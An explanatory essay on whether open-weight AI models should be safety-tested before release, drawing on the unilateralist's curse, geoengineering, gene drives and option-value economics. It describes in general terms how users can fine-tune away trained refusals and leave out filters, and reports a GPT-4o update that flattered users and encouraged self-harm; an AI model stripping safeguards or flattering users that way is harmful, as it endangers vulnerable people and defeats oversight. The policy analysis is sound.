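# Whether AI models that anyone can run cheaply should be studied for safety before open release

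## What is an open-weight model, and what is being asked?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download. Whoever downloads it can run it on their own hardware, change it and pass it on, and the developer cannot watch what they do or take the model back. Companies in China, the United States and Europe now publish open-weight language models, and on some tests the strongest match the best commercial systems. The abilities that make such models useful in programming or biology could also help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. People therefore disagree about whether a developer should study a model for safety before publishing it, how thoroughly, and what result should count as good enough.

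### Weights, and what a download contains

A language model is a very large calculation. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Repeating that step produces an answer. The weights are the numbers that the calculation multiplies and adds. Training adjusts billions of them at a time to improve the predictions, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned.

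Weights are of little use without the means to run them, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires the developer of an open-weight model to supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), an account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is a typical case. Its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, includes the files, a licence, a descriptive document called a model card, and a few lines of code that load the model. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Even the smaller size is far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so anyone may download a model like this, but fewer people can run it.

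### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

News reports and executives often call these models "open source". In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall describes the phrase as imprecise shorthand, since the developers don't usually publish their training data or code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI, which requires sufficiently detailed information about the training data in addition to the weights. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied this information. Some models are fully open, such as OLMo, which the research institute Ai2 releases with its training data and training code. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data fell from over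 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

This difference matters less for misuse than one might expect. Training data helps outsiders work out what a model has learned and why, but running or altering the model requires only the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a release as open if the weights are published, even if nothing else is. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It covers only models whose abilities in risky fields approach the current frontier, to avoid placing extra burdens on developers of the many small and specialised open models.

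A closed model's weights stay on the servers of the developer or a licensed host, and users send text and receive text back. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon among the closed releases. Some firms release the weights of one model and keep another closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta released that model's weights shortly after launching the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons.

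Most of the capable open-weight models come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026. Open-weight models from outside China include Meta's Muse Spark Open and the much smaller Muse Glimmer, Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December 2026.

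How close these models come to the best closed models depends on the task. In comparisons that Amazon (2026) ran for Ergo's launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the problems on DeepSWE, a public programming test, more than any closed model in the table. On a test of scientific computing, it scored 35.7%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 70.2%. Amazon has a commercial interest in promoting Ergo, but neither result makes Ergo look better.

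### Which safeguards survive the download

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use, and a closed service can combine several. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to any customer, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and goes mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. Anthropic can also respond to misuse it detects. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. A closed provider can also withdraw an update. In April 2025 OpenAI returned to an earlier version of its model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an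 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses that episode to show that developers give up this ability when they publish weights.

| Safeguard | In a closed service | After publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | A separate program blocks harmful text | The user can leave the program out |
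| Account checks | The provider verifies customers and allows some of them more | A website may ask for a name before the download, but copies can pass from hand to hand |
| Monitoring and bans | The provider looks for patterns of abuse and closes accounts | The developer has no view of private hardware |
| Patches and withdrawal | The provider changes or switches off the version on offer | Old copies keep working, and users decide whether to take a fix |
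| Trained refusals | Training teaches the model to decline certain requests | The refusals travel with the weights, but a user can train them away |
| Gaps in knowledge | The developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data | The gaps travel with the weights, and an attacker has to fill them |

The last column depends on whether the safeguard is built into the weights or separate from them. Casper and colleagues think filters can be very valuable to release alongside an open-weight model, but anyone who has the model can easily disable them. A company that hosts a published model for paying customers can put filters and account checks back, but these apply only to those customers.

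Kimi K3.1 Pro has a safeguard built into the model itself. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training. On Moonshot's own hard hacking test, the company reports that the published version solves 81% of the problems and an unrestricted version solves 90.5%. If these results are right, every copy has the safeguard, but it removes only a small part of the model's hacking ability.

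Users can also change the weights themselves, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of new data. Open weights are attractive in large part because people can fine-tune a model to handle a language that large developers neglect, or the paperwork of one profession. The same method can remove trained refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that with enough fine-tuning on enough data, a user can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most hope to make this onerous. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless datasets had this effect on a model.

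Closed models are vulnerable too. Carefully worded prompts can get harmful answers out of both open and closed models, and anyone who stole a closed model's weights could release them publicly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers.

### Release and misuse are separate acts

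A developer releases a model by publishing its weights, and someone else may later deliberately misuse a copy. People probably confuse release with misuse because one party can do either alone, but different people bear the consequences of each.

Developing a frontier model takes far more money and time than releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing closed frontier models at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Amazon took about six months to build Ergo. Very few organisations can therefore release a frontier model, but those that have built one can publish it by uploading it, at almost no cost.

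A misuser does not have to pay to develop the model, because the developer has already done so. The download is free. Muse Glimmer runs on a single graphics card, while the smallest version of Ergo needs at least four data-centre processors, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Misusers also don't all have to fine-tune the model themselves. One person can remove its safeguards and put the altered copy online, and Tse and colleagues note that a single such modification can reach many users.

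Distinguishing between releasing a model and running it prevents some bad arguments. We can't infer how readily companies publish large models from the fact that a criminal can run a small one on a desktop computer, or assume that a criminal could afford to run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model because it is easy to upload. The distinction also shows that the call for research before release applies to developers. Nobody expects attackers to test a model first, so only the developer can be asked to wait, and the reason for asking has to be that release changes what attackers can do.

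### Three things "research first" can mean

Under the most modest version of the proposal, the developer tests the particular model it is about to publish. Ordinary safety tests examine the model unmodified. For open weights, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends additional testing, since bad actors can fine-tune the model and remove its protections. Such testing can be quick. On 5 November 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab offered a new model, Inkling 2 Small, on its own service without publishing the weights. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said that the company intended to publish them the following week, after outside testers had finished their safety tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). By 1 December, Amazon was listing Inkling 2 Small among the open-weight models. A delay of about a week is a small burden, but a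 company that names the week of release before it has the results presumably expects to pass.

A more demanding proposal is to develop safeguards that last, by building a model so that its protections survive fine-tuning or so that it never acquires the dangerous knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes this as research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. The work has to begin much earlier than a pre-release test, because a developer that decides a month before launch to keep certain material out of the training data may have to train the model again from scratch. Casper and colleagues describe the field as nascent and set out sixteen open technical problems, from curating data to tracing altered copies.

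Research can also mean preparing defences outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers notice requests for dangerous sequences, and regularly checking computer systems, so that their owners can patch weaknesses before an attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes defences among its priorities for open-weight models, on the ground that prevention alone will not be enough once weights are public. The developer cannot do most of this work. DNA suppliers, hospitals, software companies and governments would have to do it, and it has no natural end date.

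Two people who both favour "safety research before release" may differ by a week or by many years on how long to delay release. The length of the delay they want matters more to the practical question than whether they consider themselves for or against open models.

### A demand for research and a demand for a ban

A ban would stop developers from publishing a model whatever the tests show, while a requirement for prior research would let them publish once they had met it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports releasing open-weight models on the condition that developers first evaluate the risks, and says policymakers should try to secure the benefits of sharing them. Much of the public argument has instead been about a ban. More than seventy companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,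 disputed part of their reasoning days later. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

Hedlin calls prohibition a big mistake but still wants a great deal of research. He proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars to pay American developers for open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. He thinks the research and the releases go together, because releasing models that use safer methods helps those methods spread.

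A condition on release can amount to a ban, however. Suppose a government required that no user be able to remove a model's safeguards. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, no developer could ever comply. A condition can also fail to restrict anything, as when the developer picks the test, judges the result and has already announced the release date. Thinking Machines says it will choose the most open option that the evidence supports, which is a sensible rule, but it leaves the company to decide what the evidence supports. Anyone who asks for research before release should therefore say what result would permit release, what result would stop it, and who decides.

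## Why would a cheap act open to any single actor call for research first?

The case for studying a model before publishing it is one instance of a more general argument about acts that a single party can carry out cheaply and that affect many others. Economists and philosophers developed much of this argument for other technologies, especially proposals to cool the planet. In a much older example, Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859, as many other people could have done. He reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm" (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). The population grew dramatically and destroyed large areas of farmland.

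Austin needed nobody's consent, the rabbits cost him little, and other farmers bore much of the damage. The general argument has six premises:

1. One party can carry out the act without anyone else's agreement.
2. The act costs that party little.
3. Most of the effects fall on other people.
4. The effects are hard to detect in time, or hard to reverse.
5. Nobody knows how large the effects will be, and they may be very harmful.
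6. Research can reduce the uncertainty or the harm, and it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent.

The conclusion is that the party should do the research, or let others do it, before acting.

An act that is cheap and open to any single actor avoids the checks that most large undertakings face. Someone who wants to build a dam has to persuade lenders, partners and officials, any of whom may ask what will happen downstream. Someone who can act cheaply and alone doesn't have to answer that question, and has little reason to ask it if other people will bear the damage. If the act also can't be undone, trial and error can't replace research.

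The premise about research is empirical and can be false. Austin might have learned nothing useful about rabbits from a year of study in 1858. Some acts also bring such large benefits that delaying them for a year would do more harm than the research would prevent. The downsides of research therefore include whatever people lose while they wait.

Even careful parties can produce a bad result, either because they want different things or make honest mistakes.

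### The free-driver problem

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive and benefits everyone, so each country would like the others to pay for it. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it leads the world to do too little. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) describes an opposite problem. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, and it would cost so much less than cutting emissions that one country might do it alone. Every other country would then get the same cooling, whether it wanted it or not. Weitzman calls the country that wants the most cooling the dominant free driver, because it sets the level for everyone.

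In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling. Its citizens suffer a loss of λ for every unit of cooling above that amount and 1 − λ for every unit below it. Weitzman takes λ to be more than one half, since too much geoengineering is probably more dangerous than too little. He also assumes that cooling is free and that no country can reverse what another has done. Any country that wants more cooling therefore adds it, and the total rises to the highest amount any country prefers.

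Suppose five countries with equal populations prefer 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of cooling, and λ is 3/4. Without an agreement, the most eager country decides and the world gets 8 units, which is far worse than no cooling. The summed loss of one representative citizen from each country is 18.75 at 8 units, 3.75 with no cooling, and 3.5 at 1 unit, the lowest possible.

Weitzman's remedy is a vote with unequal thresholds. Raising the amount of cooling requires the approval of a share λ of the voters, and lowering it requires only 1 − λ. He proves that the amount no such vote can overturn also has the lowest total loss. If a share s of people want more cooling, one more unit gives them a gain of s(1 − λ) and everyone else a loss of (1 − s)λ, and the gain is larger exactly when s is greater than λ. In the example, four countries out of five, more than the required three quarters, would vote to go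 from 0 units to 1. Only three would vote to go from 1 to 2, so that proposal fails.

The proof depends on everyone having the same λ, and Weitzman admits that he chose 3/4 somewhat arbitrarily. He calls his proposed world assembly almost surely naive and has no good answer to why a country would join it. The model also poses a difficulty for the argument about research, because its countries already know what they want. More research would not settle their disagreement or make an eager country less eager, though it could help them decide how much worse excess is than shortfall, and so where to set the threshold.

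### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues model a group of parties who all want what is best for everyone and disagree only because each one's estimate of the act's value contains a random error. Each party acts if its own estimate is positive, and one party is enough to carry out the act.

Suppose the act is harmful, and each party independently has a probability p of wrongly favouring it. The act happens unless all n parties judge correctly, so its probability is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, the act happens 10% of the time with one party, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The group is biased towards acting even if no individual is, because the party with the most optimistic estimate determines whether the act happens. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse and compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

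The formula applies only if the parties' errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same flawed study, they will be wrong together, and the probability stays at 10%. Real groups usually fall between these two cases, so 65% is better read as a simplified example than as a forecast.

In this model, research can reduce the chance that someone acts by mistake. In one of the paper's illustrations, the act has a true value of −1, and each party's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each party then has about a 16% chance of thinking the act worthwhile, and with four parties the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. If research halved everyone's errors, those chances would fall to about 2% and 9%. But the research has to reach the optimists, because a study read only by the most cautious party would not change what that party does.

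One objection is that intelligent parties would notice the problem and correct for it. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of five parties runs a study that is right three times in four. One party gets a favourable result, which alone makes the act 75% likely to be good. But this party's decision matters only if the other four hold back. If they are holding back because their own studies were unfavourable, the act is less than 4% likely to be good.

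A party that reasons this way will hold back too. But if everyone holds back regardless of their results, no one can learn about those results from their restraint. Each party can solve this by demanding stronger evidence when there are more parties. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger for a case in which the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone party should act on any positive estimate. With two parties, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, about 1. They doubt that people can usually do such calculations in practice, where values rarely come as neat numbers, but someone whose peers have all declined to act can at least ask why.

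Parties can also agree to let the group decide, for instance by a majority vote of everyone able to act. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. National laws can serve the same purpose within a country, but Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem recurs between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the act is the most likely to allow it.

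Giving every party a veto instead would be a mistake. If ten parties must all agree to a beneficial act, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, at least one will block it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and they cite the veto powers of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as an example. If no one could publish a model until every expert or government had approved, a single mistaken objection could block a beneficial release.

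History also offers some support for acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the colleagues who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the people who deserve a say may include many who could not have acted themselves, such as the public in Ellsberg's case. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also warns that a norm of deferring to one's peers may help already powerful groups act together.

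Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch side effects. In his view, the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with very rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

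### Solar geoengineering

Estimates of the cost of cooling the planet vary widely. Weitzman used a figure of about $8 billion a year to offset the warming projected for this century. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) gives about $18 billion a year for each degree Celsius avoided, which puts a substantial programme beyond the reach of individuals and small states. *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection* warns that published estimates tend to be optimistic, and calculates that offsetting two watts of heating per square metre could cost as much as $100 billion a year. Even that is about 11% of what the United States spent on defence in 2023.

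Stratospheric aerosol injection requires more than money. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered what it would take to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. The programme would need from just under a hundred to several hundred specialised aircraft, which do not exist today. About ten states could build them. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China could continue against strong opposition from other countries.

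The main objection depends on this opposition. Horton (2011), in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, argues that fear of a lone deployer is largely misplaced, because international pressures push states towards cooperation. In SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, he explains that a country that acted alone could face sanctions, diplomatic isolation or even military strikes. These penalties would come quickly and fall on that country, while the benefits would take years to appear and the whole world would share them. A model that counts only the cost of aircraft therefore leaves out how other countries would respond.

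Deterrence is easier because other countries would have many years in which to object. Smith (2024) estimates that roughly two decades would pass between a funded decision to start and the intended amount of cooling. However, Duffey, Henry and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft* that existing large jets could release particles at lower altitudes nearer the poles. This would be much less efficient and have more side effects for the same cooling, but more countries might be able to do it, and sooner.

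Other countries might also try to cancel the cooling. In his model, Weitzman assumes that this is difficult. Parker (2018) found in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* that nobody had seriously examined the idea, so there was little evidence at the time for or against the assumption.

Research can also make the act more likely. Northeastern University's *Toward Dangerous US Unilateralism on Solar Geoengineering* argues that a national research programme, started before any international governance exists, could open the door to American action alone. The scientists who do the research will not decide whether to use it. Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, raises a different concern, that the prospect of a technical fix might weaken efforts to cut emissions, though he finds it extremely unclear whether it would. He thinks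 the risk of a lone deployer is overstated and makes only a tentative case for research, focused on security.

According to Horton, fear of deployment by a single actor has held back research and contributed to moratoria under two international agreements. The same fear can lead people to demand either more research before anyone acts or less research so that nobody can act. Which response makes sense depends on whether the ability to act already exists, because if it doesn't, research may help create it.

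### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, rather than the usual half. Bostrom and colleagues use it as an example because a drive could make mosquitoes unable to spread malaria, but could also reduce genetic diversity or be used for sabotage. They note that a single party could release an altered organism or publish the instructions for making one.

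Suppose 1% of the animals in a well-mixed population carry a gene drive that does them no harm and passes to all their offspring. An animal in the next generation lacks the drive only if both of its parents lacked it, so the share of carriers rises to about 2%, then 4%, and passes 99% after nine generations. Real drives work less perfectly, and animals can evolve resistance, but a drive released in a small outdoor trial may still spread far beyond the animals released.

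In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found too little evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms into the environment, but supported laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials. It recommended phased testing, which moves from the laboratory to contained or confined trials and only then to wider release, with a decision at each step about whether to continue. This is probably the clearest precedent for research before an open release, since it allows the work to continue and sets out the steps required before release. Testing in stages has limits, though, because some effects on an ecosystem will appear only after the organism is living in it.

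### How far open weights fit the pattern

A developer that has trained a model can publish it without anyone else's agreement and at almost no further cost, but cannot take it back. The free-driver model also fits, because the most capable model anyone publishes determines what is available to everyone, however careful other developers are. One developer's restraint may therefore achieve little if a rival publishes something similar.

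At least eight companies have published capable open-weight models. If eight each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful release, the chance of at least one such release would be 57%. But developers read much of the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. They also have commercial reasons to publish, which the model of the unilateralist's curse leaves out. Better evidence may not stop a company that expects to gain customers from a release.

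Deterrence also works differently because a fleet of aircraft takes years to build and is hard to hide, whereas an upload gives other countries almost no time to respond. But the companies that can train frontier models are few and well known, and governments can set rules for them in advance. A government that favours open release has little reason to set such rules, which is again the problem of the most favourable country.

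The largest difference between releasing a model and spraying particles into the stratosphere is that spraying cools the planet directly, while misusing a model is a separate act from releasing it. A developer may judge the model's abilities correctly and still be wrong about who will download it or how well hospitals and software companies can defend themselves. Research before release therefore has to cover the model, the people who might use it, and the defences against misuse.

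The risk also depends on how many people obtain a copy. If a million people download a model and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack with it, the chance that at least one of them tries is 63%. The same formula applies to the unilateralist's curse, but these people are not making honest mistakes about the common good, so sharing evidence will not correct them. Most attempts may fail, or achieve only what existing tools already allowed.

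The worry that research will create the ability to act applies less to open release, because a developer with a finished model to test can already publish it. Testing may still make a release seem more credible than it should, and a detailed account of how to remove a safeguard could help an attacker, but the developer can keep such details private.

Open models also have large benefits that many people share from the day of release. For instance, researchers can examine how a model works without asking a company for access. In the unilateralist's curse, having many parties able to act causes trouble only when the act is harmful. If a release is beneficial, having many possible releasers keeps one overcautious developer from withholding it from everyone. The argument for research first is therefore strongest for a model whose release might plausibly do more harm than good, and weak for the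 many small models whose abilities are already common.

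## How do cost, detection and recall change the value of testing first?

A developer can release a withheld model later, but it can't take back a model it has already published. Economists have studied this kind of imbalance since the 1970s, first in work on wild land. They found that waiting for information can be worthwhile even when acting now looks better. The value of waiting depends on how harmful a mistake would be. For an open-weight model, that depends on how many people can afford to misuse it, whether anyone notices, and whether anyone can stop them.

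### Quasi-option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that its owner can preserve or develop, when development is permanent and the value of preservation is still unknown. Suppose clearing a forest for farmland is worth 110. Keeping the forest is worth 180 if its plants turn out to be useful and 20 if they don't, with equal probability. Keeping it is therefore worth 100 on average, so an owner who has to decide now should clear it.

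But suppose a year of research would reveal what the plants are worth, and that waiting costs the owner 10 in farm income if clearing turns out to be better. The owner then has an even chance of keeping the forest, for 180, or clearing it, for 100. Waiting is therefore worth 140 on average, 30 more than clearing the forest at once.

The 30 is the quasi-option value, the gain from putting off an irreversible choice until more information arrives. OECD's *Quasi-option value* measures it against the better of the two choices available today, here clearing the forest. It also stresses that delay has no such value unless someone learns something. If the research revealed nothing about the plants, the owner would lose 10 and clear the forest anyway.

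None of this requires the owner to dislike risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that for someone who has already decided to wait, learning more before the final choice can't lower its expected value, because they can ignore what they learn. The losses from waiting can still exceed the value of the information. Claude Henry published a similar result in 1974, and Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for it in an experiment where subjects who expected more information made less irreversible choices at the start.

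Irreversibility matters even when it is only a possibility. Viscusi (1985) found in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* that the first decision should change whenever there is some chance of getting stuck with it, though the direction of the change depends on which moves can't be undone.

The argument for waiting is weaker when people can choose how much to do, rather than only whether to act. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies people who consume something that may prove toxic as it accumulates. If they expect scientists to settle the question soon, they may reasonably consume more today, since they can cut back once they know. Better information leads to earlier caution only if people's prudence, meaning their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion to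 risk. Gollier and colleagues call the conditions for this quite restrictive but plausible. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) likewise found that some conclusions about option value need changing when development can be partial. Publishing a model's weights is closer to an all-or-nothing choice.

### A worked example

The following calculation shows how these considerations fit together for an AI model. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

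| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the model is dangerous | 5% |
| B | Benefit of releasing it | 100 |
| N | Number of people or groups willing to misuse it who can afford to | 50 |
| h | Harm that each of them causes with a dangerous model | 100 |
| a | Share of the harm that detection and recall avert | 0 |
| s | Sensitivity, the probability that a dangerous model fails the test | 60% |
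| f | False-alarm rate, the probability that a safe model fails the test | 10% |
| d | Cost of the test, including benefits lost during the delay | 5 |

If the model is dangerous, the total harm is L = N × h × (1 − a). The developer withholds a model that fails the test and releases one that passes. Testing therefore changes the outcome only when the model fails, since the developer would have released it without a test.

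A dangerous model fails with probability ps. Withholding it avoids the harm L but also gives up the benefit B, for a gain of L − B. A safe model fails with probability (1 − p)f, and withholding it loses B. The test costs d whatever the result. The expected gain from testing, compared with releasing the model untested, is therefore:

ps(L − B) − (1 − p)fB − d

With the values in the table, L is 5,000. The first term is 0.05 × 0.6 × 4,900, or 147. False alarms cost 9.5 and the test costs 5, which leaves a gain of 132.5. The next table changes one or two values at a time.

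| Case | L | Value of untested release | Value of testing first | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 5,000 | −150 | −17.5 | 132.5 |
| Detection and recall avert 70% of the harm | 1,500 | 25 | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Detection and recall avert 90% | 500 | 75 | 72.5 | −2.5 |
| Only 5 willing actors can afford misuse | 500 | 75 | 72.5 | −2.5 |
| Only 5 can afford it, and 90% of the harm is averted | 50 | 97.5 | 81.5 | −16 |
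| Weak model, with p at 0.2% | 5,000 | 90 | 80.9 | −9.1 |

The number of people who can afford to misuse a model matters more when detection and recall avert less of the harm. Each additional person raises the value of the test by 3 if none of the harm is averted, compared with only 0.3 if detection and recall avert 90% of it. The test may therefore not be justified for a dangerous model that very few people can afford to run, or for one that thousands can misuse through a service that catches and stops nearly all of them.

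Detection and recall also depend on each other to reduce harm. If defenders notice 80% of the misuse and can stop half of what they notice, they avert 40% of the harm. They would avert none of the harm if they noticed all the misuse but couldn't stop any of it.

The last row shows why testing every small model to the same standard would be wasteful. That model would do just as much harm if it were dangerous, but it is so unlikely to be dangerous that false alarms and the cost of testing outweigh the harm that testing prevents.

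The formula includes everyone's gains and losses, but the developer alone decides whether to run the test. Suppose the developer would receive the whole benefit but bear only a tenth of the damage. It would then count L as 500 rather than 5,000 and see the test as a loss of 2.5, even though the test would produce a gain of 132.5 for everyone combined.

### When withholding is better than testing

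Testing the model before release raises the expected value from −150 to −17.5. This gain of 132.5 is large because releasing the model untested is a very bad alternative. Never releasing it has a value of 0, which is better than either option.

In this case the test misses 40% of dangerous models, so a model that passes still has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. The expected harm from releasing it is 114, more than the benefit of 100. The best decision is therefore to withhold the model whatever the result, so by the OECD's standard the test has no value.

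With the other values unchanged, testing first beats withholding once the test catches more than about 67% of dangerous models, and it is worth 31.5 if the test catches 80%. With the original test, testing first is still the best of the three options for a less harmful model, with L between about 583 and 4,125, as in the row where detection and recall avert 70% of the harm. Below that range the developer should publish without this test, and above it the developer needs a better test or should keep the model closed.

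"Test before release" is therefore an incomplete rule, because a developer could run the test in the original example, publish the model after it passes, and still expect publishing it to do more harm than good.

### Unknown probabilities, extreme harm and repairs

Nobody knows p for a new frontier model to within a few percentage points, but we can still calculate the values of p at which the decision changes. With the original values, testing beats untested release if p is above about 0.5%, and beats withholding if p is below about 4.1%. Two people who put the chance of danger at 1% and 4% can therefore agree to test. Someone who puts it at 10% will want to withhold the model or find a better test, and someone who puts it at 0.1% will want to release it without testing.

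Without probabilities, a decision-maker can still compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad, a rule Bouglet and Vergnaud study in *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities*. In the example, the worst outcome is −4,900 for untested release and −4,905 for testing first, since a dangerous model may pass the test. The rule therefore favours withholding the model. It would also favour withholding any other model that might cause more harm than benefit, however small the chance, so it offers little help in deciding which models to test.

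The harm from each misuser is uncertain too, and the average may depend mostly on a few extreme cases. Suppose that 99 attacks in 100 each cause harm of 100, and the other causes 10,000. The average is then 199, about twice the harm from a typical attack. When detection and recall avert 90% of the harm, this higher average alone turns the loss of 2.5 into a gain of about 12. A short record of past attacks could easily miss the extreme case. However, anyone can make a test look worthwhile by imagining a large enough disaster, so a claim about extreme harm needs an account of how that harm would happen.

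The formula also assumes that a model that fails the test is never released, so it understates the value of testing. In the original example 12.5% of models fail, and about three quarters of these are safe. A developer that looked more closely could clear many of the safe ones and perhaps repair some of the dangerous ones. If it could clear or repair every failed model at no cost, the gain from testing would rise by 12.5. For the weak model it would rise by about 10, enough to turn the loss of 9.1 into a gain of 1. But real repairs cost money and may fail, and a repair to an open-weight model also has to survive fine-tuning.

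Time spent on testing can also help people outside the company. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) notes that scaling up a technology slowly gives people time to change laws, do safety research or develop vaccines. If advance warning let defenders prevent a fifth of the harm from dangerous models that pass the test, testing first in the original example would be worth 2.5 instead of −17.5, slightly better than withholding.

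### Learning from tests or from use

Some economists have asked how quickly society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Their answers depend largely on where the evidence of harm comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can move from an old technology to a faster-growing new one, sector by sector. The new technology may have disastrous uses, and if a disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether the danger exists, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely. In their numerical example, society starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it would take 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

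The best policy in this model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie mostly in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of them. When the possible damage is small, adoption should be faster when growth is faster.

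Acemoglu and Lensman also find that any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, for the same reason that the developer in the worked example skips its test. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about their input values, so the figures of 40 and 60 years don't show how long a developer should hold back a model. They say that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

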